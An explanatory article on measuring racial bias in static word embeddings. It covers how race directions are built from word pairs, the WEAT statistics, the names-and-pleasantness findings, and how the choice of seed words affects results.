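# Racial bias audits of embeddings: word pairs, race directions and what they measure

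## Word embeddings and the idea of a bias direction

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. A computer program learns these numbers from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The text reflects the prejudices of the people who wrote it, and some of those prejudices pass into the vectors. A racial bias audit of an embedding is an attempt to find and measure them. One way is to take pairs of words such as "black" and "white" or "African" and "European", subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and combine the differences into a single line through the space of vectors, called a race direction. The researcher then looks at where words such as "lawyer" or "criminal" fall along that line. Researchers first applied this method to gender, in 2016, and the version for race uses nearly all the same techniques.

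### Vectors from contexts

Embeddings rest on linguists' observation in the 1950s that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi goes well with garlic and rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences. The crudest way to capture this pattern with a computer is to count how often every other word appears within, say, four words of each word in the vocabulary. In counts from Wikipedia, "computer" appears near "digital" 1,670 times and "pie" 5 times, while for "cherry" the counts are 2 and 442. Each word's row of counts is already a vector, though a very long one made up mostly of zeros.

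Word2vec, a software package from 2013, replaces the counting with a guessing task. Each word starts with a random vector of fixed length, typically between 50 and 1,000 numbers. The program then moves through the text, pairing each word with its real neighbours and with a few random words. In "a tablespoon of apricot jam", for example, it pairs "apricot" with "jam" and also with a random word such as "aardvark". For each pair, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results to get their dot product, x. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns x into a probability that the pair is genuine. The program then adjusts the vectors so that real pairs score higher and random pairs lower. After training, the researcher keeps only the vectors.

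GloVe, another widely used method, fits its vectors to co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus. FastText extends word2vec with vectors for fragments of words, which helps it represent rare word forms. All three methods produce static embeddings, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence.

Two words get similar vectors when they appear near the same other words, whether or not they ever appear together. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) call this a second-order relation in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* and object to its use as a measure of bias. The similarity of "nurse" to "she", for example, partly reflects shared contexts such as "midwife", which mix gender with occupation. The same caution applies to race, because a word can lie near "black" if the two appear in similar contexts, even if no sentence links them.

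It is hard to test how much of the structure behind a text its word vectors preserve, because nobody knows the structure behind ordinary writing. Otte, van Wieringen and Koet (2026), in *Word embeddings from text corpora*, therefore used a structure they had designed themselves. They simulated 80,000 shoppers in a supermarket with 40 shelves, treated the 804,422 product selections as a text, and trained GloVe on it. Distances between product vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with distances through the network of shelves, where 1 would be a perfect match. On average, 61% of a product's neighbours in the shop were also among its nearest vectors. The vectors reproduced the layout well but misplaced a fair number of products, and the data were far cleaner than newspaper prose.

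### Five operations

The method needs only five operations on vectors. They work the same way on two numbers as on three hundred.

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Divides the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths; runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction) | (3, 4) and (4, 3): (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Difference vector | Subtracts one vector from another | (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0) |
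| Centroid | Averages a set of vectors | (5, 2) and (3, 4) give (4, 3) |
| Projection | Takes the dot product of a word's vector with a direction of length 1 | (4, 0) cut to length 1 is (1, 0); the word (3, 4) then falls at 3 |
| Principal component analysis | Finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most | For (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the horizontal direction accounts for 8 of 10 units of squared spread, or 80% |

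Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two words are. It divides the dot product of the two word vectors by the product of their lengths, because frequent words tend to have longer vectors in count-based spaces and therefore higher raw dot products. Using counts for three context words, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 for "digital" and "information" but 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

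Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels whatever the two words have in common. "King" and "queen" share royalty, so the subtraction ideally leaves gender, and "man" minus "woman" should leave much the same thing. That is why king − man + woman lands near "queen". A researcher can project any other word's vector onto such a difference vector to find the word's position along that direction. If both vectors have length 1, the projection equals their cosine.

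Researchers use principal component analysis when several difference vectors point in roughly the same direction. A component's explained variance is the share of the variation it accounts for. If one component accounts for too little, the researcher can keep two or more and work with a subspace, the set of all points that combinations of those directions can reach.

### A gender direction from ten pairs

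*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used a public word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. The study kept 26,377 common words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1. The paper's title comes from applying the arithmetic that finds "queen" to the same embedding, which completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

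They began with a single word pair, projecting occupation words onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were near the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were near the "he" end. Ten crowdworkers rated each occupation for gender stereotype, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. Projections from a GloVe embedding of web pages had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original ones, so the pattern was not specific to one newspaper corpus or one algorithm.

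Simple counting can miss such a pattern. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find unusual. A count of these phrases would therefore associate nursing with men, but in the embedding "nurse" is still closer to the female words. This favours second-order similarity. However, Rekabsaz and colleagues later found that a normalised count of direct co-occurrences tracked the real share of women in American occupations better than the vector measures did.

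A direction computed from a single word pair is unreliable, partly because words have several meanings. "Man" can mean humanity, or be an exclamation or a verb, and "grandfather" can be a verb meaning to exempt from a new rule. Pairs also differ in the biases they carry, and any finite sample of text adds noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. They computed the principal components of the ten difference vectors and found that the first explained most of the variance. For ten random vectors of the same length, the explained variance fell gradually from one component to the next. They took the first component of the difference vectors as the gender direction.

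To check the word pairs, the researchers asked crowdworkers in the United States for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are male or female by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They kept the 50 most frequent female and the 50 most frequent male suggestions from each list. They then used each pair, such as she/he, to classify every word by which member of the pair was closer to it in the embedding. For most pairs, the results matched the crowdworkers' answers on roughly 80 to 90% of words, compared with 50% for guessing. On the definitional words, herself/himself and daughter/son were the most accurate, at 93%, while Mary/John reached only 75%. Female/male was 75% accurate on the stereotypical words.

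These figures are respectable, but they are for each word pair separately, not the combined direction, and the test words were the ones people thought of most readily. Sorting "waitress" from "menswear" by gender is also easier than measuring how strongly "lawyer" is associated with one gender.

Once a direction is chosen, bias can be defined geometrically. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) summarize the intuition that a word that ought to be neutral should be equally far from "he" and "she". By this definition, being closer to either one is bias. The definition depends on someone having already decided which words ought to be neutral.

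Bolukbasi and colleagues tested race only in their closing discussion, using one word pair. On the direction from "whites" to "minorities", the occupations nearest "whites" included "parliamentarian", "legislator" and "lawyer"; those nearest "minorities" were "butler", "footballer", "socialite" and "crooner". They called the matter subtle and left it to future work. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended the 2016 approach to race and religion. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same method, with ten racial pairs in place of the ten gender pairs. Gender was an easier place to start, because English has many word pairs that differ in little but gender, including "she" and "he", and has no racial equivalent of those pronouns.

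### What an audit is, and who runs one

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, intended to hold someone accountable. Auditors are internal if they have a contract with the organisation behind the target and external if they don't. Under this definition, a widely used open-source model can stand in for a commercial product, but a study of bias in the abstract does not qualify as an audit. Embedding researchers often use "audit" more loosely, for any systematic check of the associations between social groups and other words.

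Developers may run such a check to find out whether a model is fit for use. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), their internal audits serve quality assurance and legal compliance, but outsiders tend not to regard them as credible. Social scientists may run one to study the text itself, since embeddings let them analyze more text than a person could read. Ma, Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China*, trained embeddings on state-controlled media from 1950 to 2019. They found that stereotypes of ethnicity changed little through political upheavals, while those of gender and economic class changed greatly. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) applies word2vec to historical newspapers to assess gender and racial bias, after first testing whether the vectors are stable. This test is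 sensible because word2vec starts from random numbers and can give different results on the same text. Jurafsky and Martin recommend training several embeddings on resampled documents and averaging the results.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares the associations of a medical language model with word frequencies in the hospital notes it was trained on. Of 32 statistically significant associations with racial groups, 21 contradicted the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. ClinicalBERT is not a static embedding, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's associations as an accurate record of its training text.

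Jurafsky and Martin distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of something people want, such as jobs or credit. For example, a recruitment search that relies on embeddings might rank a qualified programmer lower because of a name. Representational harm is demeaning or ignoring a group. Their example is a 2017 finding by Caliskan and colleagues that in GloVe, names such as "Leroy" and "Shaniqua" lay closer to unpleasant words, and names such as "Brad" and "Courtney" closer to pleasant ones. An audit of the vectors directly examines associations of this second kind, but whether anyone loses a job because of them depends on the system that uses the vectors.

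### Race, ethnicity and the words for them

The following working definitions distinguish four terms. Race is a social classification of people by perceived physical features, especially skin colour, and supposed ancestry. Ethnicity is membership of a group that shares a culture, language, history or sense of common descent. An ethnonym is a name for an ethnic group or people, such as "Zulu", "Hispanic" or "Arab". A regional term is a word for a place or for people from it, such as "Africa", "Asian" or "European". Researchers may use regional terms to stand for racial groups.

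Studies routinely mix colour terms with ethnonyms and regional terms. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) works with five groups: Arab/Middle Eastern, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. Black and White are colour terms, and the rest are ethnonyms or regional terms. To find typical first names for each group, the paper averages the embeddings of phrases such as "Arab person" and "Black American community" into a centroid for that group and measures how close each name lies to it, a calculation that can be done with any kind of word.

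### An older technology still in use

AI systems no longer run on static embeddings, which give each word a single vector. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the standard reason with the word "bank", whose vector has to combine the meanings of a place that keeps money and the side of a river. Similarly, the vector for "black" has to cover its use for coffee, ink and people. Current language models instead compute contextual representations, which give each word a new vector in each sentence.

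Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that static embeddings remain a good default for social science because a researcher can average them, draw directions through them and inspect a word's nearest neighbours to see what a result means. Contextual vectors separate the senses of a word, but they mix meaning with syntax, capital letters and punctuation. They also differ between the model's layers, so the researcher has to choose a layer and justify the choice. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) notes that static vectors take less computing than contextual ones. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) presents new static vectors from updated corpora that include the vocabulary of the past decade, and *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses GloVe so that a word keeps the same vector when the words around it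 change.

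## From word pairs to a race direction and a score

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, studied the associations of social class in twentieth-century American books. They built directions for affluence, gender and several other distinctions, and tested one for race. They released their code and word lists, so anyone can follow the whole calculation. The race list has only seven pairs, compared with 42 for affluence and ten for gender. The seven are black/white, blacks/whites, African/caucasian, African/European, Afro/Anglo, Black/White and Blacks/Whites. Four of these are the same two colour words, in the singular and plural, with and without a capital letter, and "African" appears twice.

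### The calculation in the released code

The script in *Geometry of Culture*, the online repository that accompanies the article, works in five steps:

1. Divide the vector of each word by its own length, so that every word has length 1.
2. In each pair, subtract the second word's vector from the first's.
3. Divide each difference by its own length.
4. Average the differences.
5. Divide the average by its own length.

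In symbols, let u(v) stand for a vector v divided by its length, and let (a₁, b₁) to (aₙ, bₙ) be the pairs. Then

dᵢ = u(u(aᵢ) − u(bᵢ))

g = u((d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n)

and g is the race direction. Because the words for Black people come first in each pair, positive scores lie toward the Black pole and negative scores toward the white one. Reversing every pair would flip the signs and change nothing else.

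Step 3 gives every pair the same weight. The formula printed in the article omits this step and averages the raw differences, which vary in length. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of c, their difference has length √(2 − 2c). A pair with a cosine of 0.8 therefore gives a difference of length 0.63, and a pair with a cosine of 0.28 gives one of length 1.2. In a raw average, the second pair would count for almost twice as much as the first.

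Weighting the pairs equally stops one pair from dominating the result. But if two words have nearly identical vectors, the small difference between them may be mostly noise, and step 3 scales it up to the same length as the others.

### What capital letters do to the list

An embedding treats "Black" and "black" as different words unless someone converts the text to lower case before training. The Google News embedding keeps capitals, so Kozlowski and colleagues could use all seven race pairs with it. For most of their analyses, they trained their own embeddings on five-word sequences from Google's collection of digitised books, converting the text to lower case so that rare words would occur more often. They report that this reduced the race list to five pairs.

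The count of five surviving pairs depends on whether the list is also converted to lower case. The table compares looking up the pairs as the released file spells them with looking them up in lower case.

| Pair in the released file | Looked up as written | With the list in lower case |
|---|---|---|
| black/white | found | kept |
| blacks/whites | found | kept |
| African/caucasian | "African" missing | african/caucasian |
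| African/European | both missing | african/european |
| Afro/Anglo | both missing | afro/anglo |
| Black/White | both missing | repeats black/white |
| Blacks/Whites | both missing | repeats blacks/whites |

The second method gives the article's five pairs once repeats are removed. But the released script doesn't do this conversion. It looks up each word as written and, if a word is missing, leaves the pair out of the average without a warning. On a lower-case embedding, the unchanged script therefore computes the race direction from two pairs, black/white and blacks/whites.

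The sets of pairs also differ in their share of colour words, which make up four of the seven original pairs, two of the five that the article reports, and both pairs that an exact search finds. Kozlowski and colleagues warn that the line from "black" to "white" probably picks up colour associations unrelated to race. They left race out of their historical analysis partly because of such difficulties.

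Lower-casing merges "African" with "african" and keeps all its contexts. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead discarded every word that contained an upper-case letter, which removes the usual spelling and everything the program learned about it. Capitalization matters even in an embedding that keeps capitals. The article's appendix prints one pair as African/Caucasian, but the released file has "caucasian", and "Caucasian" and "caucasian" are separate entries with different vectors.

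### Centroids and principal components

Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, describe two alternatives to averaging pairs. One of them, which they call "pooled", does without pairs altogether. The researcher averages all the words for one group, averages all the words for the other, and subtracts:

g = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n − (b₁ + … + bₘ)/m

The sets can have different sizes, which is convenient when a word has no obvious opposite. If they have the same size, the result is exactly the average of the raw pair differences:

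[(a₁ − b₁) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)]/n = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n − (b₁ + … + bₙ)/n

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the words were paired, because a sum is the same in any order. Matching "black" with "European" and "African" with "white" would give the same vector. The identity holds only if repeated words are counted as often as they occur in the pairs. "African" occurs twice in the seven pairs on the Kozlowski list, so a researcher who pools only the six distinct words gives it a weight of 1/6 instead of 2/7 and gets a slightly different direction.

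Kozlowski and colleagues compared averaged pairs with pooled words and found nearly identical results. They attributed the small discrepancy to averaging before computing cosines. But under the formula in their article, both methods would give the same vector and therefore the same cosines. The released code also rescales each pair's difference, which makes the two vectors differ.

The other alternative is principal component analysis, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender. To extract a direction from pairs, the researcher first centres each pair by subtracting the midpoint between the two words from both of them. This turns a pair into two opposite vectors, (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. The first principal component is then the vector v of length 1 that makes the following sum as large as possible:

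[v · (a₁ − b₁)]² + … + [v · (aₙ − bₙ)]²

Centring the pairs prevents a mistake that is easy to make with standard software. Many programs subtract the average of their input vectors before looking for components. If the inputs are the plain differences, that average is the shared direction the researcher wants, and subtracting it leaves only the variation among pairs. Centred pairs have an average of zero, so the subtraction removes nothing. Stoltz and colleagues instead avoid the problem by standardising the numbers within each difference vector, which also gives the pairs equal influence.

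Because the formula uses squares, long differences weigh even more than they do in a raw average, and the sign of each difference drops out. The analysis therefore finds a line but doesn't identify which end is which, so the researcher has to label the ends by checking where the seed words fall.

Principal component analysis can also find the wrong direction. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove this with a small two-dimensional example in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*. In a version with convenient numbers, one group has the words (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their partners in the other group are (1, −2) and (1, 2). The first group is on the left and the second on the right, so the difference between their centroids is horizontal. But the words in each pair are further apart vertically than horizontally, so the first principal component is vertical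 and accounts for 80% of the variance. A word directly above the centre gets the highest possible score, though it is equally close to both groups, and a word directly to the right of the centre gets zero.

Something similar happens with real data. Schröder and colleagues took 25 gender pairs in BERT, a language model from 2018, and found that the pairs' individual directions had little in common. The first component mostly followed two pairs that differed sharply from the rest, and it fitted the remaining pairs better after those two were removed. They recommend comparing the component with each pair's own direction before using it. This check takes very little work, and it is at least as important for a list of seven race pairs as for a list of 25 gender pairs.

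### The same four words through every method

Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions and contains these invented vectors, all of length 1:

- "black" (1, 0) and "African" (0.6, 0.8)
- "white" (0.8, 0.6) and "European" (−0.6, 0.8)

Take the pairs black/white and African/European. The differences are (0.2, −0.6), with length 0.63, and (1.2, 0), with length 1.2.

The Kozlowski code rescales the two raw differences to (0.32, −0.95) and (1, 0). Their average is (0.66, −0.47), which becomes (0.81, −0.58) when rescaled to length 1. For the pooled method, the centroids are (0.8, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.7), so their difference is (0.7, −0.3), the same as the average of the two raw differences. Rescaled to length 1, it becomes (0.92, −0.39). Principal component analysis gives (0.99, −0.11), which explains 81% of the variance.

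The African/European difference is exactly horizontal and is the longer of the two differences. It has half the influence on the direction computed in the code, which is 36 degrees below the horizontal. It has more influence on the raw average, which is 23 degrees below, and nearly all the influence when the lengths are squared, which gives a direction 6 degrees below.

Swapping the partners gives the pairs black/European and African/white. The table shows the directions under both pairings, and the scores of two more words with invented vectors, "rap" at (0.8, −0.6) and "opera" at (0, 1).

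| Method | Pairing | Direction | "rap" | "opera" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid difference | either | (0.92, −0.39) | 0.97 | −0.39 |
| Kozlowski code | original | (0.81, −0.58) | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| Kozlowski code | swapped | (0.58, 0.81) | −0.02 | 0.81 |
| First principal component | original | (0.99, −0.11) | 0.86 | −0.11 |
| First principal component | swapped | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.99 | −0.45 |

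With the code, the swap rotates the race direction by 90 degrees and moves "opera" from the white side to the Black side. This happens because "African" and "white" are close together in this toy space. Their difference, (−0.2, 0.2), is small and points the wrong way, but step 3 stretches it enough to cancel most of the other pair's difference.

The principal component moves less, but its explained variance rises from 81% to 99.8%, even though one of the two pairs now runs backwards. Squaring removes the sign, so a pair that points in exactly the wrong direction adds as much to the explained variance as one that points in the right direction. A high explained variance shows that the differences lie along one line, but not whether each pair has the same group at the same end.

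Real lists seldom give results this bad. When Kozlowski and colleagues matched their 42 words for wealth with their 42 words for poverty at random, the resulting directions agreed with survey ratings only slightly less well than those from the hand-made pairs. With that many pairs, a few odd ones do little harm. They report no such test for race, which has at most seven pairs, and only two after an exact search in lower-case text.

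### From a direction to a score

The simplest score is the projection, which is how the table above rates "rap" and "opera":

score(w) = u(w) · g

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a word whose vector is at right angles to the direction scores 0. Some researchers leave the word's vector at its original length, which gives words with longer vectors more extreme scores.

Rekabsaz and colleagues set this method beside two others that do without a separate direction. One computes a word's cosine with each group's centroid and subtracts:

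cos(w, ā) − cos(w, b̄)

where ā and b̄ are the centroids. The other comes from WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. It computes the word's cosine with every seed word separately, averages within each group, and then subtracts:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over the words a in A − average of cos(w, b) over the words b in B

These two formulas can give different results. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a short centroid, and a cosine ignores length, so the centroid method in effect gives more weight to the group whose seed words are more scattered. In the toy embedding, the centroid for "white" and "European" has length 0.71 and the other centroid has length 0.89. A word that points along (0.3, 0.7) has a WEAT association of exactly 0, which is neutral, but the difference between its cosines with the two centroids is −0.20.

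WEAT's measure turns out to be a projection in disguise. If all vectors have length 1, each cosine is just a dot product, and the word can be taken outside the averages:

s(w, A, B) = average of w · a − average of w · b = w · (ā − b̄)

A word's WEAT association is therefore its dot product with the centroid difference. In the toy example, the cosines of "rap" with "black" and "African" are 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4. Its cosines with "white" and "European" are 0.28 and −0.96, which average −0.34. The association is 0.4 − (−0.34) = 0.74. The dot product with the centroid difference gives the same result, (0.8, −0.6) · (0.7, −0.3) = 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74. So WEAT associations and projections onto a pooled race direction rank all words identically.

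Their numbers still differ, because WEAT doesn't rescale the centroid difference to length 1. In the example that difference has length 0.76, and the projection of 0.97 becomes an association of 0.74. Schröder and colleagues point out that this makes the size of an association hard to compare between models, since the gap between the two groups' centroids differs from one model to the next. They measured it for gender in ten language models and got values from 0.198 to 5.206. (The top value can't come from vectors of length 1, whose centroids are never more than 2 apart, so the original lengths evidently play a part as well.)

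### WEAT's effect size and permutation test

WEAT goes on to compare two sets of words, X and Y, which it calls targets. The seed words in A and B are the attributes. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test. In that psychological test, people sort words with two keys, and they answer faster when the concepts sharing a key seem to them to belong together. WEAT uses cosines in place of reaction times. Its test statistic is

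S = sum of s(x, A, B) over the words x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over the words y in Y

and its effect size is

d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

The effect size, d, measures how well the two sets separate. Researchers borrow the usual labels from psychology, which call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Schröder and colleagues prove that d always lies between −2 and 2 when the sets are of equal size.

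In the toy embedding, let X be "rap" and "jazz", with "jazz" at (0, −1), and let Y be "opera" and "bluegrass", with "bluegrass" at (−0.8, 0.6). Their associations with the race words are 0.74, 0.30, −0.30 and −0.74. X averages 0.52 and Y averages −0.52, a gap of 1.04. The standard deviation of all four associations is 0.565, so d = 1.04 / 0.565 = 1.84.

That figure uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than that. With the sample version, the effect size drops to 1.60, and the maximum for four words drops from 2 to 1.73. With 64 words, the two versions give almost the same result.

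The permutation test measures how often a random division of the same words would separate them as well as the real one does. The program pools X and Y, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recomputes S each time. The p-value is the share of splits with a higher S than the real one. Four words allow six splits, and the real one has the highest S, at 2.08. Caliskan and colleagues' formula counts only larger values, so it gives p = 0. Their description in words also counts equal values, which includes the real split itself and gives p = 1/6. Two sets of 32 words allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ splits, so the choice between the two definitions hardly matters, and programs sample only some of the splits. The words are not a random sample from any larger set, which limits what the p-value can mean.

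A large d can also come from tiny associations. If every association in the example were a hundredth of its size, the gap and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.84. Conversely, if X and Y each contain one word that leans strongly toward one group and one that leans equally strongly toward the other, the averages cancel and d is 0, although all four words are biased. Schröder and colleagues observed a milder form of this in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A short list of stereotypically male and female jobs separated more clearly than a longer one but had a lower effect size. They conclude that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but shouldn't be used to measure its size.

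### Names and pleasantness

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on race as soon as they had devised it, and their test remains the standard reference. For targets, they used typically European American and African American first names instead of words for racial groups. The attributes were pleasant words such as "freedom" and "rainbow" and unpleasant ones such as "poison" and "jail". The embedding was GloVe, trained on 840 billion words of web text that kept its capital letters.

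Some of the names came from the original psychological study. Others came from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Caliskan and colleagues tested the résumé names with two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, one long and one short, and repeated all the tests with word2vec vectors from Google News.

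| Source of the names | Words per attribute set | Effect size in GloVe | Effect size in word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological study | 25 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Résumé experiment | 25 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Résumé experiment | 8 | 1.28 | 0.72 |

In all six tests, the European American names were closer to the pleasant words, with p-values of 0.01 or less. The psychological study had found an effect size of 1.17 among 26 people, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because their "subjects" are words and nothing in an embedding corresponds to variation between people.

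The result has a consistent direction but varies in size. For the first set of names, it is 1.41 in one embedding and 0.58 in the other. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker replication to the news corpus, which is about a tenth the size of the web corpus, so uncommon names have noisier vectors. Rare names had already affected the GloVe test, where 18 of the 50 African American names from the psychological study were too infrequent to use. The researchers removed 18 European American names at random to keep the sets equal.

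In this test the axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant and the names are the words that receive scores. A race direction does it the other way round, with race words defining the axis and everything else receiving scores. For the gap between the two sets, the choice makes no difference. With vectors of length 1, the top half of the effect size equals

(x̄ − ȳ) · (ā − b̄)

the dot product of one centroid difference with the other, and a dot product is the same in either order. A direction built from the names and projected onto pleasantness gives the same number as a pleasantness direction projected onto the names.

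The effect size does change when the words swap roles, because its denominator, the spread of the scores, depends on which words are scored. In the toy embedding, scoring music genres along the race direction gave a gap of 1.04 and an effect size of 1.84. If the genres define the axis and the four race words are scored instead, the gap is still 1.04, but the scores are more spread out and the effect size is 1.13. Two researchers could therefore use the same vectors and the same four sets of words, and one would report a much larger effect.

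The names result also depends on the shape of the embedding. Cosine measures similarity well only if vectors are spread roughly evenly in all directions, and in practice they cluster in some directions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for this by "whitening" the vectors, which means subtracting the average vector and then rescaling the space so that the variance is the same in every direction. In a smaller GloVe embedding than the one Caliskan and colleagues used, whitening reduced the effect for the names from the psychological study from 0.95 to 0.24, which is no longer statistically significant. In word2vec, it fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The effects for the résumé names fell from about 1.3 to about 0.8 in both embeddings and remained significant.

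Ono and colleagues ran 21 race tests across seven models. Before whitening, 17 were significant, and eight of those were no longer significant afterwards. But in one model, a version of RoBERTa trained to spread its vectors more evenly, all three race effects grew after whitening.

The smaller figures may be more accurate for GloVe, because whitening also brought its cosines closer to people's ratings of how related two words are, raising the rank correlation on one standard test from 0.48 to 0.59. For word2vec, the race effects shrank just as much, but the same correlation fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66, so this test gives no reason to think the smaller figures are more accurate.

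## The words chosen to stand for race

A researcher building a race direction has to pick words for each racial group, but no English word refers only to race. "Black" is also a colour, "Africa" is a continent, and Black and white Americans share the surname "Jackson". Researchers have tried at least six kinds of seed word. Kozlowski and colleagues mainly used colour terms. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) used surnames to trace how American writing portrayed Asian and Hispanic people. Manzini and colleagues combined colour terms with the names of continents and kept a separate list of stereotyped roles.

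| Kind of seed word | Examples | Who used them |
|---|---|---|
| Colour terms | black, white | Kozlowski and colleagues |
| Ethnonyms | Anglo | Kozlowski and colleagues |
| Regional terms | africa, europe, asian | Manzini and colleagues |
| First names | Lakisha, Darnell | Caliskan and colleagues |
| Surnames | huang, garcia | Garg and colleagues |
| Stereotyped roles | criminal, manager | Manzini and colleagues |

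### First names

First names avoid the ambiguity of "black", which also describes things like coffee and ink, but they have other problems. The 32 African American names that Caliskan and colleagues took from the psychological study include Jamel, Lakisha and Tyrone. Six of the 32 (Darnell, Ebony, Lamont, Shaniqua, Tyree and Tyrone) also appear in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. That study's Black names also include Aretha, Chadwick, Denzel and Luther, each of which recalls a famous Black American, so associations with celebrities may affect its embedding-based ranking. Its Asian men's names are Chinese, Japanese and Korean, with none from India or Pakistan.

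The same names can also give different results in different embeddings. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) repeats the test of names and pleasantness with Caliskan and colleagues' setup. The effect size was 1.35 in GloVe, 0.41 in fastText and −0.27 in word2vec. A negative value means that the African American names were closer to the pleasant words. The word2vec result isn't statistically significant, but Caliskan and colleagues had found effects between 0.58 and 1.24 in the other direction.

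*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) uses an algorithm to cluster the vectors of first names instead of relying on hand-picked lists. The racial make-up of each cluster is examined only afterwards. This stops researchers from choosing names they already find stereotypical, though the clusters need not match racial groups.

### Where researchers get their lists

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias, and traced each paper's words to their source when they could. The sets cover race, gender, class, religion and other topics.

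| Source of the words | Papers, out of 18 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The texts under study | 7 | Frequent words can have unintended effects |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 | A word's frequency or meaning may differ in the new texts |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers may skip their own checks |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 | The researchers' own biases |
| Dictionaries and other word collections | 3 | Earlier checks may not hold for a new subject |
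| Crowdworkers | 2 | Popular stereotypes get into the list |
| Census and other population data | 2 | Mostly American, with crude categories |

The counts add up to 32 because a paper can draw on several sources. Word lists have become very easy to re-use. WEFE, a software library for measuring and reducing bias in embeddings, includes the lists from Manzini and colleagues, so a researcher can load their Asian, Black and white word sets with one command.

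Antoniak and Mimno had trouble finding some of the word lists, and for one paper they never found the full list. Some authors had written their lists directly into their code, and some projects had contradictory versions in different places.

Some of the lists also have problems of definition. One set of words for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a researcher who uses it to test whether a text associates women with housework has partly assumed the answer. The unpleasant words in Caliskan and colleagues' test include "jail", "poverty" and "cancer". African American names could therefore lie near the unpleasant words because journalists write about poverty and imprisonment in Black neighbourhoods, even if those journalists express no dislike of anyone. That association would still be worth knowing about.

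### Different lists for the same group

To find out how much the choice of words matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained word2vec on small collections of the kind a social scientist might study: eleven weeks of *New York Times* articles, a set of Wikipedia articles, and book reviews from Goodreads. They drew 20 random resamples of each collection and trained a separate embedding on each resample to tell real differences from noise.

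They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They took six published lists of female words and computed the cosine similarity between each list and the average of the unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography. Depending on the list, the scholar could find no difference between the genres or a large one. The pretrained Google News embedding showed similar variation.

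One of the six lists consists of stereotypically female jobs, such as "nanny" and "secretary", so some disagreement is unsurprising, but the other five contain words that are female by definition. English has a much clearer vocabulary for gender than for race, so race lists are unlikely to agree better.

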